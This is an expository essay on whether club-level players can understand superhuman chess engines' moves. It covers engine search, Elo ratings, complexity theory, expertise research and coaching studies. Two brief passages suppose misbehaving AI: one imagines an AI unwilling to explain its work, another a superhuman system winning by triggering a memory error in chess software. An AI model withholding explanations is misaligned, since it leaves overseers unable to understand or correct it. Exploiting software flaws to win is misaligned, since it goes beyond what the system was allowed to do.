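# Whether ordinary practitioners can understand superhuman performance at a narrow task

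## Chess engines, ratings and what counts as understanding a move

A chess engine is a program that takes a position and returns the move it ranks highest. Engines have been beating the best human players since the mid-2000s. Go programs overtook the top professionals about ten years later, and AI systems now outperform experts in parts of mathematics. Very few people can produce work of this standard, but anyone can look at it. Stockfish, for example, is usually ranked the strongest chess engine, and it is free to download and runs on a phone. The question is whether people can understand a move they could never have found themselves.

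Suppose a club player loses a game, puts it into an engine, and learns that a quiet pawn push on move 24 would have won. She tries every defence she can think of, finds that the engine can beat each one, and is convinced that the push wins. She still cannot say what was wrong with the sensible move she played instead. This happens to much stronger players too. In a 2019 game against Magnus Carlsen, the former world champion Viswanathan Anand pushed a pawn to d4, where Stockfish's first choice is to push a different pawn, to c4. Press and Golubev (2026) open *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs* with this example, and point out that an engine's evaluation ranks the moves but leaves out the chess ideas behind the ranking.

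### How an engine chooses a move

An engine builds a search tree from the legal moves in a position, the opponent's replies to each, the replies to those, and so on. It cannot follow the tree to the end of the game, so at some depth it stops and gives each position a number, called the evaluation. The usual unit is the centipawn, a hundredth of a pawn, and positive numbers mean the engine's side stands better. The engine then works backwards, assuming that each side will choose its best move. Suppose move A allows two replies, worth +300 and −100, and move B allows two replies, worth +50 and +80. The opponent would choose the −100 reply to A and the +50 reply to B, so A is worth −100, B is worth +50, and the engine plays B. The resulting sequence of best moves for both sides is called the main line.

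Stockfish works this way, using a neural network to evaluate positions and a shortcut called alpha-beta pruning. Once the search has found that B is worth +50 and that A has a reply worth −100, the engine skips the remaining replies to A because they cannot make A better than B. The Stockfish developers report that it searches more than 500 million positions a second on the fastest hardware.

AlphaZero, which the company DeepMind introduced in 2017, examines far fewer positions and relies more heavily on a policy and value network. This is one neural network with two outputs. Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Chessformer*, build the same pair into their own chess model: the value output estimates the chances of a win, a draw and a loss, and the policy output spreads probability over the possible moves. AlphaZero combines the two in a procedure called Monte Carlo tree search, which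 repeats three steps:

1. Starting from the current position, the program walks down the tree. At each position it takes the move with the highest value of Q + c × P × √N / (1 + n). Q is the average evaluation of what the search has found behind that move so far, on a scale from −1 to 1. P is the probability from the policy output, N counts visits to the position, n counts visits to the move, and c is a constant.
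2. When the walk reaches a position that is not yet in the tree, the network evaluates it and assigns probabilities to the moves available there.
3. The program carries the evaluation back up the path, switching the sign at every turn because what is good for one side is bad for the other, and updates the averages and counts.

The second term in the formula is a bonus for promising moves with few visits. With c = 1 and 100 visits to the position, a move with probability 0.4 and no visits gets a bonus of 4. After 39 visits the bonus falls to 0.1, and the choice depends mainly on the average evaluation. When time runs out, the program plays the move with the most visits. During training it plays against itself, and the network learns to predict both the result of each game and how the search divided its visits among the moves.

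Neither procedure includes a step that produces a reason for the move. The engine outputs a move, a numerical evaluation and a main line, based on a search of many positions and a neural network's calculations. The evaluation is often small. Press and Golubev study positions where the best move is worth 75 to 125 centipawns, which corresponds to a winning chance of roughly 57–61%. A club player who follows the main line in such a position may reach the end and still not see who is better.

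### How far apart the players are

Chess players measure strength by Elo rating, a number that has meaning only next to somebody else's. If a player's rating exceeds the opponent's by d points, then

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)),

where a win counts 1, a draw ½ and a loss 0. Between equals d is 0 and the expected score is 0.5. At a gap of 400 points the power of ten is 10^(−1), so the stronger player's expected score is 1/1.1, or 0.91. At 800 points it is 1/1.01, or 0.99. An expected score of 0.91 does not mean a 91% chance of winning, since 82 wins and 18 draws in a hundred games would also produce it. Ratings then correct themselves against results. In the notation of ICU's *Basic Rating Formulae* (the ICU is the Irish Chess Union), the new rating is Ro + K × (A − E): the old rating plus a constant K times the difference between actual and expected score.

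The international chess federation, FIDE, uses a fixed table, which the formula closely approximates according to FIDE's *Some comments on the Rating system*. In the regulations that FIDE (2023) approved, the table gives the favourite an expected score of 0.92 for a gap of 400 points and 1.0 for any gap above 735. A grandmaster rated 2650 therefore gains nothing by beating a player rated 1900, an example from ChessBase's *Why FIDE dropped the 400 point rule*. The formula would give an expected score of 0.987. Underdogs seem to do slightly better in real games than the table predicts at 400 points. ChessBase's *The Elo rating system* counts 836 games with exactly that gap, in which the favourites scored 88.2%.

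Carlsen leads the human list for December 2026 with 2804, his lowest rating since November 2010, and Fabiano Caruana and Hikaru Nakamura are 12 points behind him, according to ChessBase's *FIDE ratings* (2026). A typical club player's rating is harder to estimate because FIDE publishes no ratings below 1400. The median rating on the website Lichess is close to 1500, but ratings there often run higher than those elsewhere. Most club players are probably rated between 1400 and 2000 over the board, and 1600 is a usable round figure. A player rated 1600 could expect to score about one point in a thousand games against Carlsen, if the rating formula holds for so large a gap.

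Stockfish is the strongest chess engine. Its developers released the current version, Stockfish 19, in September 2026, and in their tests it rated up to 44 points higher than Stockfish 18. Stockfish's absolute rating depends on the list. The Computer Chess Rating Lists (CCRL), a volunteer testing project, put it at about 3650 on their main list. Banks's *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)* (2026) gives Stockfish 18 a rating of 4093 on one of the project's other lists and 3829 on another, both for chess variants that shuffle the starting position.

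Subtracting 2804 from one of these numbers and putting the result into the formula would be a mistake. A rating summarises results within a pool of players, and top engines and top humans no longer play each other in the rated games that would connect their pools. Pohl (2026), in *UHO-Top15 Engines Ratinglist*, sets Stockfish 17.1 at 3854 by definition and calls his unit "Celo", for computer Elo, because he holds that engines have no realistic ratings on the human scale. The differences between engines' ratings also depend on the method. From the same 120,000 games, Pohl puts Stockfish 17.1 ahead of the engine Stormphrax by 187 points if he counts single games, and by 451 if he counts games in pairs. Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who has also worked on engines, argued in a forum thread, *a direct comparison of FIDE and CCRL rating systems*, that tests between engines overstate the differences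 they would show on the human scale.

In 2020 the Stockfish developers estimated that Stockfish 11, on an ordinary four-core processor, would be evenly matched with the human champion if the champion had a thousand times as much thinking time. No such match took place. Several stronger versions have followed, and although the size of the engines' lead is uncertain, nobody doubts that they are ahead.

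### Five grades of understanding

"She understands the move" can mean at least five things, and studies of the subject do not all test the same one.

1. **Checking.** She can confirm that the move works, by playing it out against the replies.
2. **Explaining.** She can give a true reason for it.
3. **Transfer.** She can use the idea to find good moves in new positions.
4. **Predicting.** She can say what the system will play next, without running it.
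5. **Knowing the computation.** She knows how the system arrived at its choice.

Checking a move sometimes also explains it. Press and Golubev leave forced checkmates out of their tests because the engine's line is itself the explanation. But a true reason fails to transfer to other positions more often than one might expect. In one of their examples, "Black has a pawn on d6" is true in the sample position after the good move and false in those after the weaker one. It is also true in a nearby position where a later mistake has thrown the advantage away, so it cannot be what makes the good move good. They call such reasons brittle. When they asked eight large language models for reasons directly, most of the answers were brittle, and the best model averaged only 17% on their measure of how well a reason holds up in positions it was not built on.

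Prediction is easy to score by counting how often the guess matches the move. Monroe and colleagues have a network, Maia-3, predict human players' moves, rather than the reverse, and it gets 57.1% of them right. Maia-3 does not explain why people play as they do, which is some evidence that prediction can get a long way without explanation.

Anyone who has followed the description of tree search above knows the engine's computation in a shallow sense. Deeper knowledge would include what a network's internal activity stands for in a given position. Researchers investigate this with probes, which are simple models trained to read a chosen concept out of that activity. Press and Golubev say that their measure does not capture this deeper knowledge, because a reason can generalise well without matching anything the engine did.

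A very simple position separates all five. White has a king on d5 and a pawn on e4, Black has only a king, on e7, and it is White's turn. White wins by getting the pawn to the far end of the board, where it becomes a queen. The only winning move is to step the king sideways to e5. Pushing the pawn to e5 looks natural but lets Black draw.

A patient beginner can check this, because Black has only five legal replies to the king move, and against each of them White's king gets ahead of the pawn and clears its path. The move wins because it gives White what players call the opposition. The kings face each other with one square between them, and whoever has to move must give way. The beginner might instead say that the move wins because the king now stands in front of its pawn. The king does stand there, but that isn't enough to explain the win, since the same position with White to move is a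 draw.

Somebody can learn that sentence and still fail at transfer, which requires knowing where the idea stops working as well as the idea itself. For example, if the whole position is shifted sideways until the pawn is on the edge of the board, taking the opposition no longer wins, because Black's king can shelter in the corner.

Such a player may be unable to predict the engine's moves. If Black answers the winning move by retreating to d8, White can advance the king to d6, e6 or f6, and all three win. Which one the engine plays depends on details of the program unrelated to the opposition. Conversely, a child who has noticed only that the engine tends to line up the kings could have predicted the first move without knowing that it wins.

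An engine may find the king move by looking it up. Many engines can consult an endgame table, a database that holds the exact result for every position with few pieces left, and when they do, the opposition plays no part in the choice. A strong player who explains the move perfectly would then be wrong to say that the engine chose it that way, while a programmer who has never heard of the opposition may correctly describe how the engine chose it.

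### Ordinary practitioners and elite ones

An ordinary practitioner is someone who practises an activity without being among its best. In chess this means a club player rated around 1600, in Go a regular amateur, and in mathematics perhaps a mathematician reading a proof from outside her speciality. Complete beginners are a different case, since they may not know the terms needed to follow an explanation.

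Much of the evidence comes from players well above the level of ordinary practitioners. DeepMind tried to teach AlphaZero's concepts to four grandmasters. In Press and Golubev's study, fifteen titled masters chose the better of two explanations for the same position. When two of them judged the same question, they agreed 63% of the time, so even at that level it is not obvious which explanation is better. Preferring one explanation to another is also weaker evidence of understanding than using one to find a good move.

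A grandmaster rated 2500 is 900 points above our club player, for an expected score of 0.994. That gap reflects differences that directly affect understanding. The grandmaster can check a line in her head where the club player has to trust the engine, and a phrase like "the knight has no good squares" reminds her of hundreds of examples and the club player of perhaps three. So the fact that grandmasters can understand an idea does not show that club players can. But if grandmasters cannot understand it after careful teaching, club players probably will not either, though a strong player's habits might occasionally get in the way of something a weaker player would simply accept.

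The pawn ending shows how little a test on experts can establish. Every grandmaster has known the opposition since childhood, so a grandmaster who is shown the king move will check it, explain it and apply the idea elsewhere within seconds. An experimenter could not infer from this whether a club player could learn it in an afternoon, or at all.

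## Why learning an idea is easier than inventing it, and where that argument stops

Newton and Leibniz invented calculus in the late seventeenth century, and ordinary sixteen-year-olds now learn a good part of it in a school year, though hardly any of them could have invented it. So people can sometimes understand what someone far more able discovered. That a club chess player could never have found Stockfish's move is weak evidence that she can't learn why it works.

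A commenter on the web forum LessWrong guessed, on what they called gut instinct, that inventing calculus is about a thousand times harder than learning it from a polished textbook. It isn't clear what unit this refers to. If it is hours of work, and a student needs 200 hours to learn calculus, then inventing it would take 200,000 hours, or about a hundred working years. That isn't absurd if one includes the work of the earlier mathematicians Newton and Leibniz built on, but nobody has measured it.

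Learning an idea takes less effort than inventing it in large part because the student doesn't have to search. An inventor doesn't know which idea will solve the problem, or whether any idea will, while a student is told both at the start. Chess players get part of this advantage when they are told that a position contains a win, because they then look much harder than they would in a game. The student also skips the dead ends, which may have taken the inventor longer than the successful route.

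Learning calculus is easier than inventing it partly because teachers have had three centuries to improve the explanation. For example, on the curve y = x², if x grows by a small amount h, the height grows by (x + h)² − x² = 2xh + h². Dividing by h gives 2x + h, which approaches the slope, 2x, as h shrinks towards zero. Newton and Leibniz could do this calculation, but neither had a good answer to the objection that h can't be nonzero when we divide by it and zero in the next line. Nineteenth-century mathematicians answered it by defining a limit precisely, and a student today may learn that answer in the first week, so she starts with a better account than the inventors had.

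She may also be learning less than they knew. Many students can use the rule that x² has slope 2x but can't derive it, and they usually don't see the full proofs until university. Part of the factor of a thousand, whatever its true size, comes from comparing deep understanding with shallow understanding.

When an idea is new, people haven't had time to learn to teach it well. Asimov Press' *The Legibility Problem* says scientists took generations to absorb frameworks such as germ theory, evolution and quantum mechanics, and suggests that AI could compress such changes into years or months, with people struggling to keep up. A chess engine's move is an extreme case. The engine finds the move for the club player, and its main line helps her avoid some dead ends, but it doesn't put the idea into words. If nobody else has explained the idea, she or her coach still has to invent the explanation.

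### Finding a mate and checking one

In chess, one can calculate part of the saving. Suppose each side always has 30 legal moves, which is about right for the middle of a game, and White can force checkmate in three. The sequence is five single moves long, three by White and two by Black. An exhaustive search covers 30⁵ sequences, or 24.3 million.

Now suppose someone is given the solution: White's first move, White's answer to each reply, and the mating move after each second reply. Only Black's choices now multiply the work, so there are 30² = 900 defences to check. At one line a second, the search would take 281 days without a break, and the check would take 15 minutes. Stockfish, at 500 million positions a second, would need about a twentieth of a second for the search.

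Checking this mate in three takes 27,000 times less work than finding it, a factor of 30 for each White move the checker doesn't have to search for. The factor would be 900 for a mate in two and 810,000 for a mate in four, so how much easier checking is than finding depends on the length of the mate.

People don't work through 24.3 million lines, or even 900. A strong player looks at checks and captures first, and a king in check usually has only a few legal replies. The 900 defences also tend to fall into groups. If White threatens mate on h7, the short explanation that Black must deal with that threat rules out every reply that ignores it.

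The same asymmetry is central to computational complexity theory, which studies how the time needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size. In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, Aaronson (2011) compares the gaps that interest the field to the gap between reading one 400-page book and reading every possible 400-page book. The class P contains the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size n, such as n². The class NP contains the problems for which a computer can recognise a correct solution in polynomial time, even if finding one is very hard. A large Sudoku is a typical example.

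In a 1956 letter to John von Neumann, Kurt Gödel raised the question of whether finding a proof is really harder than checking one. A computer could look for a proof of up to n symbols by checking all 2ⁿ strings, but this is infeasible when n is 1,000. If some method needed only about n or n² steps, Gödel wrote, machines could replace mathematicians' thinking on yes-or-no questions, apart from the choice of axioms. Aaronson compares P equalling NP to a world where everyone who can appreciate a great symphony could also compose one. Nobody has proved that P and NP differ, though nearly all complexity theorists assume they do. If they do differ, there are problems whose solutions can be checked quickly but that have no quick general method for finding them.

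### Quiet moves

The 900 lines are enough to prove that White's move forces mate, but not that it is the only move that does. To prove that, someone would have to show that each of the other 29 first moves fails. For each one, they would give a good Black reply, try all 30 White continuations, give a good Black reply to each, and then try all 30 White moves again. This takes 29 × 30 × 30 = 26,100 lines.

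A quiet move is much harder to check. Suppose an engine rates a pawn push 90 centipawns better than the alternatives. The line doesn't end in checkmate or any other event that would confirm the rating. With perfect play every chess position is a win, a draw or a loss, so "slightly better" is closer to a forecast of how games from the position tend to go than a description of perfect play.

Suppose the advantage becomes visible after ten more moves by each side. Even if somebody supplies White's reply to every move, Black's 30 choices per turn produce 30¹⁰ lines, about 590 trillion, and the engine's main line is one of them. Going through them at one a second would take 19 million years, and someone would still have to judge the position at the end of each.

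The club player may still learn a reason for the move, for example that the push leaves Black's knight without a good square. This reason is short, and she can try it out in her own games. But she has no proof that it is the true reason, so she may accept an explanation that is plausible but brittle. In a forced mate, checking the moves would expose a bad explanation. Here she would find out slowly, by losing games, or might never find out.

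### What the complexity of chess implies

It is hard to use complexity theory to settle whether such a check exists for ordinary chess, because the theory describes how difficulty grows with the size of the board, and that size is fixed at 8×8. Theorists therefore study generalised chess, on an n×n board with correspondingly more pieces, and ask whether White can force a win from a given position.

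Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved in 1981 that this problem is EXPTIME-complete, as *Computational Complexity of Games and Puzzles* (2018) recounts, and J. M. Robson proved the same for Go in 1983. Every algorithm for the problem therefore needs exponential time on its hardest positions. This has been proved, unlike the belief that P and NP differ, and *Playing Games with Algorithms*, a survey of the field, counts such results among the few true lower bounds in complexity theory.

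For a learner, certificates matter more than algorithms. A certificate is evidence, such as a filled-in Sudoku, that lets somebody confirm an answer quickly. Manurung states in *Computational Intractability of Fischer Random Chess* that generalised chess has no short certificates unless NP and EXPTIME are the same class, which hardly anyone expects. The mate calculation makes this plausible, because the obvious certificate for a mate in n moves is White's full set of answers, which covers 30ⁿ⁻¹ lines, or 900 for a mate in three and about 20 trillion for a mate in ten.

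For games with a reasonable limit on the number of moves, an examiner can check a claim about which side wins without learning why it is true. The examiner asks the person making the claim a series of randomly chosen questions about polynomials. If the claim is true, correct answers exist, and if it is false, the questions will almost certainly expose it. *A visit from Alice and Bob* mentions chess and Go among the problems that such an interactive proof can handle. An examiner could become convinced that White wins at chess without learning anything about how to play. No engine currently provides such proofs, and answering the questions might require astronomical computing power.

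People may still be able to understand chess. The theorem concerns the hardest positions on ever larger boards, and the positions in a club game may be nothing like them. A huge number of possibilities doesn't necessarily make a game hard, either. Fraenkel points out that nim, even at a moderate size, has more possible moves than chess but a very easy winning strategy. In nim, players take turns removing any number of objects from one heap, and whoever takes the last object wins. The winning strategy is to write the heap sizes in binary and leave an even number of 1s in every column. For example, heaps of 3, 4 and 5 become 011, 100 and 101. Only the middle column has an odd number of 1s, and taking two objects from the heap of 3 makes it even without changing the other columns.

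The explanation for why this works is also short. Any move from an all-even position changes one heap, which makes at least one column odd, and the other player can always make every column even again. An empty table is all even, so the player who keeps making the columns even takes the last object. A child who has learned this understands perfect play with any number of heaps.

The 1981 theorem shows that no rule as quick as nim's can work for chess on boards of every size. It leaves open whether one exists for the 8×8 board, although centuries of looking have produced only rules of thumb. In the 2004 post *Is Chess ripe for foundational exposition/research?*, a contributor to a mailing list on the foundations of mathematics took the theorem as evidence that principles may capture much of chess but will always leave a "large, hard core of tactics that resists simple analysis". This seems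 a reasonable guess about ordinary chess, but it doesn't follow from the theorem.

A simple method can also produce results that are hard to explain. *An Analogy for Interpretability* describes a program that plays perfect chess by working backwards as an engine does, but through the complete game tree. Anyone can understand this program from a paragraph. No computer could run it, because the number of possible move sequences grows too quickly, from 20 for one move to 400 for two and 8,902 for three. But even if one could, knowing how the program worked would not help us see why it moved its rook. Endgame tables, which the same procedure produces for positions with few pieces, already contain long wins that may have no explanation shorter than the table itself.

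### Understanding afterwards and predicting beforehand

Anyone who could predict every move Stockfish makes could play as well as Stockfish by making those moves herself. A large rating gap therefore means that the weaker player will often fail to predict the stronger one's moves, but it doesn't determine whether she can understand a move once she has seen it.

The distinction between learning an idea and inventing it is central to a LessWrong discussion of whether people could understand what a superhuman AI does. The opening post used chess as the hopeful example. A good player can mostly follow AlphaZero's games, even though they can look alien, because AlphaZero is still playing chess. One participant extended the point to technology, arguing that someone from the 1500s, before Newtonian physics, could learn how a nuclear bomb works from a patient teacher, and that people today could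 probably learn how an AI's cure for ageing worked.

Another participant objected that the average person of that period was illiterate, superstitious and barely able to add. The reply was that one could test something similar now by paying to educate an adult who cannot read up to university level. Nobody in the discussion reported trying this. The disagreement may be smaller than it looks, since both sides could accept that the lesson would take years.

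The participant who brought up the bomb also conceded that being able to learn an idea is little help before anyone has explained it. If sixteenth-century Britain fought the present-day United States, the British could in principle learn nuclear physics, but this wouldn't change who won. They wouldn't know what was coming, or that there was any physics to ask about. Likewise, a club chess player can follow a combination perfectly when her opponent explains it after the game, even though she couldn't defend against it during play.

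The example also depends on a cooperative teacher. A visitor from the 1500s who spent a day walking around a nuclear plant would learn almost nothing about how it worked. He would need textbooks that broke the subject into steps, and someone willing to write them. An AI might be unwilling to explain, or it might be unable to because it is very good at the task but poor at judging what a human reader finds difficult. Chess engines fail to teach only for the second reason.

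### Whether people can grasp any explanation

The physicist David Deutsch holds that humans can eventually understand anything that can be explained. The forum thread *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* quotes the main passage on this from his book *The Beginning of Infinity*, in which he replies to the astronomer Martin Rees. Rees had suggested that some aspects of reality might be beyond our brains, as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's. Deutsch answers that if our brains lack only speed or memory, we can make up the difference with computers, as we have long done with pencil and paper. If they lack something that no amount of automation could supply, then Rees's claim amounts to saying that part of the world has no explanation, which Deutsch regards as an appeal to the supernatural.

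In an interview with Dwarkesh Patel, David Deutsch expanded on his argument about hardware. A brain can run any program that a computer can, given enough time and memory. Suppose an alien has a special organ for a concept that we lack. That organ can only be another computer, so we could connect our brains to an artificial device that does the same job.

Several people in the thread thought this argument confuses running a program with understanding it. One said that with an infinite notebook and infinite time, he could probably compute a value of the Ackermann function, which grows so fast that even small inputs give numbers far too long to write out. He would follow every instruction and still not understand the result. Another imagined teaching his kindergarten self the rules for manipulating symbols in Boolean logic. The child could apply the rules but wouldn't know what they were for,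 and if he forgot one, he couldn't work it out again.

A defender replied that Deutsch never equates computing with explaining, and the text supports this, since he treats the two halves of the dilemma separately. But then the fact that brains are general-purpose computers is not enough to show that people can reach every explanation, and as one critic noted, a person would have trouble noticing an idea that no person could think of. Deutsch answers in Patel's interview that anyone who calls something impossible must explain why it is. Mathematicians gave such an explanation when they proved that some propositions are undecidable, but he does not count a general warning against hubris as one.

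Some philosophers have tried to meet it, including Noam Chomsky, Jerry Fodor and Colin McGinn (Boudry, Vlerick and Edis, 2020, *The end of science?*). Fodor argued that any finite mind has a structure that limits the thoughts it can have. McGinn argued more specifically that humans understand things by breaking them into simple elements that interact by laws, and that some things, including consciousness, may not be understandable that way. David Wolpert (2022) raises a related worry about language. He calls it perhaps the most important aid to thought that people have developed, but a horribly limited one, and asks whether mathematics has inherited its limits.

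Boudry and colleagues think these arguments conflate having a correct theory with being able to picture what it says. Mathematicians can work out that a tesseract, the four-dimensional version of a cube, has 16 corners and 32 edges, but they can't visualise one. Physicists make extremely accurate predictions with quantum mechanics even though they find it bewildering. Boudry and colleagues also object to judging human limits by a single unaided brain. Probably no individual understands every detail behind the discovery of the Higgs boson, but the scientific community does. If there is a limit, they expect progress to become slower and more expensive but never stop completely.

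A chess engine seems hard to understand more because its calculations are long than because they are strange. Its search and its network consist of simple arithmetic steps that follow known rules, the sort of thing McGinn thinks human minds can handle, but there are billions of them. A person could follow any one step. If the only reason for a move were a list of 590 trillion lines, though, nobody could hold it in mind, and Deutsch could fairly say that the list isn't an explanation. He told Scientific American, in *Is Science Infinite?*, that "nothing worth understanding will always remain a mystery". That claim covers only things worth understanding, so it is compatible with a great many good chess moves having no explanation of any useful length.

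The argument is also less useful to ordinary practitioners than it first seems. Patel asked whether the 21–24% of American adults who scored at the lowest level of a national literacy survey could learn quantum computing. Some of them could not find the expiry date on a driving licence. Deutsch said they could, except for people with brain defects. He said they lack knowledge and sometimes the will to acquire it, just as an English speaker may like the idea of knowing Mandarin but never want it enough to study. Even if he is right, a club player who needed ten years of hard training to follow an engine's idea would no longer be a club player by the time she understood it. The collective understanding that Boudry and colleagues describe is also of limited help to her, because the chess world can understand a move that she doesn't.

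### How far chess resembles anything else

Chess has fixed rules that everyone knows, so an engine can only make legal moves on a board of 64 squares, with checkmate as the goal. But one participant in the LessWrong discussion pointed out that outside the rulebook, chess exists only as particular implementations. A superhuman opponent playing against chess software might enter a few meaningless-looking inputs, trigger a memory error and win before the first move. Knowing chess would not help a spectator understand how it had won.

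Chess may also have less left to discover than other domains. Matt Clancy, responding to an essay that took reassurance from how familiar engine chess looks, suggested that the game might be too constrained for radically new ideas. He argued that if Go has more possible strategies, then finding more ideas there that humans had missed or could barely follow would suggest that the gap between humans and machines widens as domains become more open. Commenters on *Why I'm Sceptical of Foom* similarly argued that chess limits how good anyone can get, since perfect players would presumably draw every game, while the limit on what an intelligent system could do in the world is probably far higher. One of them asked whether anybody had checked how close engines are to perfect play.

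Deutsch, by contrast, told Patel that a blank network trained on past data could work out good chess moves, but that the same approach would not work in the economy, where most value comes from new ideas such as the smartphone. On this view, a system that could produce such ideas would also be a general explainer, and its ideas would be explanations that people could learn.

Openness might even make some things easier to follow. In a small endgame, a computer can find the answer by trying everything, and there may be no explanation shorter than the search itself. Nobody can try every possible virus or machine, so a system that designs a good one needs some way of ruling out most of the possibilities without looking at them. If it does this using ideas, someone might be able to teach them. The opening post's author accepted this contrast between search and insight, but worried that the system's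 shortcuts could be intuitions that no human shares, which would let it do things people could not follow. He was less worried about cities and metro systems, because a design that residents can't find their way around is a bad design.

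## How weaker players see the play of stronger humans

Strong human players also rely on intuitions that most people don't share, and weaker players have been trying to learn from them for centuries. The gap between a club player and a grandmaster is therefore a useful baseline. If a club player can't understand a grandmaster's moves even with a willing teacher, she is unlikely to understand an engine's. Ericsson, in *Protocol Analysis and Expert Thought*, notes that the moves of grandmasters and world champions often puzzle club players.

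### What a master sees in five seconds

The Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot studied why masters find good chess moves that weaker players overlook. He gave players a position, asked them to think aloud while they chose a move, and analysed the transcripts in a book that appeared in Dutch in 1946 and later in English (de Groot (1978), *Thought and Choice in Chess*). According to the summary in *Perception in Chess* (Chase and Simon (1973)), masters began with good moves, while weaker players spent much of their time working out the consequences of bad ones. Masters did not look much further ahead, and they considered about as many possibilities as weaker players, perhaps fewer.

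Later research complicated this a little. When 22 players, from strong amateurs to grandmasters, went through the same procedure, the grandmasters and international masters searched faster than the rest. Even so, de Groot's grandmasters seldom looked at more than a hundred continuations before choosing a move, which is a tiny search by computer standards.

De Groot also showed players a position for a few seconds and asked them to rebuild it from memory. Masters could do this almost perfectly. Chase and Simon repeated the test with a master, a Class A player (a strong club player, rated roughly 1800 to 2000) and a beginner. Each saw a position for five seconds and then tried to rebuild it on an empty board. Some positions came from real games, and others had the same pieces scattered at random.

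| Average number of pieces placed correctly | Master | Class A player | Beginner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real middle game (24–26 pieces) | 16 | 8 | 4 |
| Real endgame (12–15 pieces) | 8 | 7 | 4 |
| Random middle game | about 2 | about 2.5 | about 3 |

The master's advantage disappeared on the random boards, so he didn't simply have a better memory. Chase and Simon concluded that he remembered the pieces in groups, which they called chunks. If short-term memory holds about five items, someone who recalls more than 20 pieces must be storing them in groups of four or five.

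Chase and Simon used the timing of the placements to look for the chunks. Players put pieces down in quick bursts with longer pauses in between. In a second task, players copied a position that stayed in view, and the pieces they placed after a single glance came at similarly short intervals, seldom more than two seconds apart. Chase and Simon took each burst to be one chunk.

The master did worse than de Groot's masters, who had placed 23 or 24 of 25 pieces correctly. Some of the new positions came from the middle of an exchange of pieces, and he complained that he couldn't get the "sense" of them. On nine calmer positions, he placed 81% of the pieces correctly and the beginner placed 33%. He recognised four of the nine from master games, but scored only slightly higher on those (83%) than on the others (79%).

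Textbooks later reported that experts have no advantage on random material. Gobet and Simon (1996), in *Recall of rapidly presented random chess positions is a function of skill*, collected 13 experiments and found that the strongest group recalled more than the weakest in 12 of them. The exception was the 1973 study, which had three players. If skill made no difference, the probability of the strongest group doing better in 12 or more of the 13 would be 14 in 8,192, or 0.0017.

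The effect is small, though. Players rated 400 points higher place about one more piece on a random board and about five more on a real one. At that rate, a grandmaster rated 2500 would place about two more pieces than a club player rated 1600 in a random position, and about eleven more in a real one. Gobet and Simon think the chunk theory predicts the small advantage, because a player who knows more patterns will find more of them in a random position by chance. Their computer simulation behaved the same way.

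Chunking also starts early in training. *The cognitive difference between amateur and expert chess players* (Petrova, 2026) reports an experiment on 51 university students with between six months and two years of basic training. They too remembered real positions better than random ones. Their recall of real positions explained 35% of the differences in their skill, more than any general mental ability tested. That percentage is rough because the skill ratings came from a puzzle test with only ten positions.

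### Recognising instead of calculating

Suppose Black's king is on g8 behind pawns on f7, g7 and h7, and White can put a rook on e8 with check. A beginner has to go through the king's five neighbouring squares to see that the pawns occupy three and the rook controls the other two. Then she has to look for a black piece that could capture the rook or block the check. A stronger player recognises a weak back rank before considering any move, and only has to check that nothing spoils the pattern. If the h-pawn were on h6, for example, the king could escape to h7.

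A master's explanation can fail when the weaker player doesn't know the pattern it names. "The back rank is weak" is a complete reason only for someone who already knows that pattern. The usual estimate is that a master stores around 50,000 chunks, and Simon and Chase put the practice needed for a high level of expertise at about 10,000 hours. Together these figures imply learning about five chunks per hour of practice over ten years. The chunks also seem to be tied to particular squares, since players remember a position less well when it is mirrored.

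To understand one move, however, a club player needs only the few of those 50,000 patterns that matter in the position, and a teacher can point them out. The theory is therefore better at explaining why she can't play like a master than at explaining why she would fail to understand a master's moves.

### Why masters have trouble explaining

The teacher may not know which patterns mattered. Chase and Simon thought that a player's perception of the board was too fast, and probably too inaccessible to introspection, for anyone to get an accurate verbal description of it.

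Jan Kulveit, who works on AI safety, argues that mastery is often a well-trained black box. He compares human experts to AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program. AlphaGo's tree search is easy to show because it is a series of board positions. But its neural network produces something like a feeling about who is winning, which depends on a huge number of earlier games and is hard to turn into reasons. Kulveit thinks that in human experts, a separate process often supplies the reasons after the decision. One sign of this is that refuting the stated reason doesn't change the expert's mind. He expects that a Go master would become much weaker if he had to play whichever moves he could best justify.

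Kulveit offers this as an analogy rather than an experimental result, though the research on chunks fits it fairly well. The master's explanations can still be true. A grandmaster may choose the winning king move in a pawn ending purely by recognition and then say, correctly, that it takes the opposition. This explains why the move wins, which is usually what a student wants to know, but not how she found it. When an expert has only a feeling to go on, Kulveit suggests describing the experience behind it. "I've had this ending fifty times and White usually wins" gives the student grounds for believing the verdict but doesn't explain why it is right.

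Experts also misjudge what beginners find hard. In 1999 Pamela Hinds asked people of varying expertise to predict how long novices would take to complete a complex task. Those with the most expertise made the worst predictions because they underestimated the time, and techniques meant to correct the error did little good. Tullis and Feder (2022) cite studies in which teachers of many subjects and age groups overestimated what their students knew. If the same holds in chess, a player rated 2000 might explain a grandmaster's move to a club player better than the grandmaster could.

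### What lessons and books achieve

Chess players have long taught each other. Strong players publish games with comments on the important moves, and a coach can ask a student to explain her thinking and then correct it. At least some of this teaching probably works, but few studies measure how well.

Burgoyne, Nye and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Domain-Specific Experience on Chess Skill*, reanalysed data on 377 players with an average peak rating of 2087. They compared formal instruction, private or in groups, with a combined measure of solitary study, tournament play and number of chess books owned. A player one standard deviation higher on the combined measure had a peak rating about 165 points higher, other things being equal. The figure for instruction was about 50 points. Instruction didn't make study more effective, although earlier researchers had expected it to.

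This is weak evidence against coaching, because the players chose whether to take lessons and the data cover years of instruction but not its quality. In a sample of 178 chess players, Debatin, Hopp and colleagues (2021) found that practice predicted performance better when it was higher in quality and better suited to the individual, which is what a good coach is supposed to provide. The number of books a player owned and hours of study each had a correlation of 0.58 with peak rating. That is some reason to think annotated games help, but strong players probably also buy more books because they are strong.

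*Not All Practice Is Created Equal* (2026) followed 44,213 players on the website Chess.com and found that deliberate practice was associated with 3.61 times as much improvement per hour as playing games, though the players spent more than 90% of their time on games. But *Longitudinal Effects of Different Types of Practice* found that among 533 international players, the number of games played was the best predictor of rating. Both results could be true, since an activity that fills most of a player's time can predict her rating well even if she improves less per hour of it.

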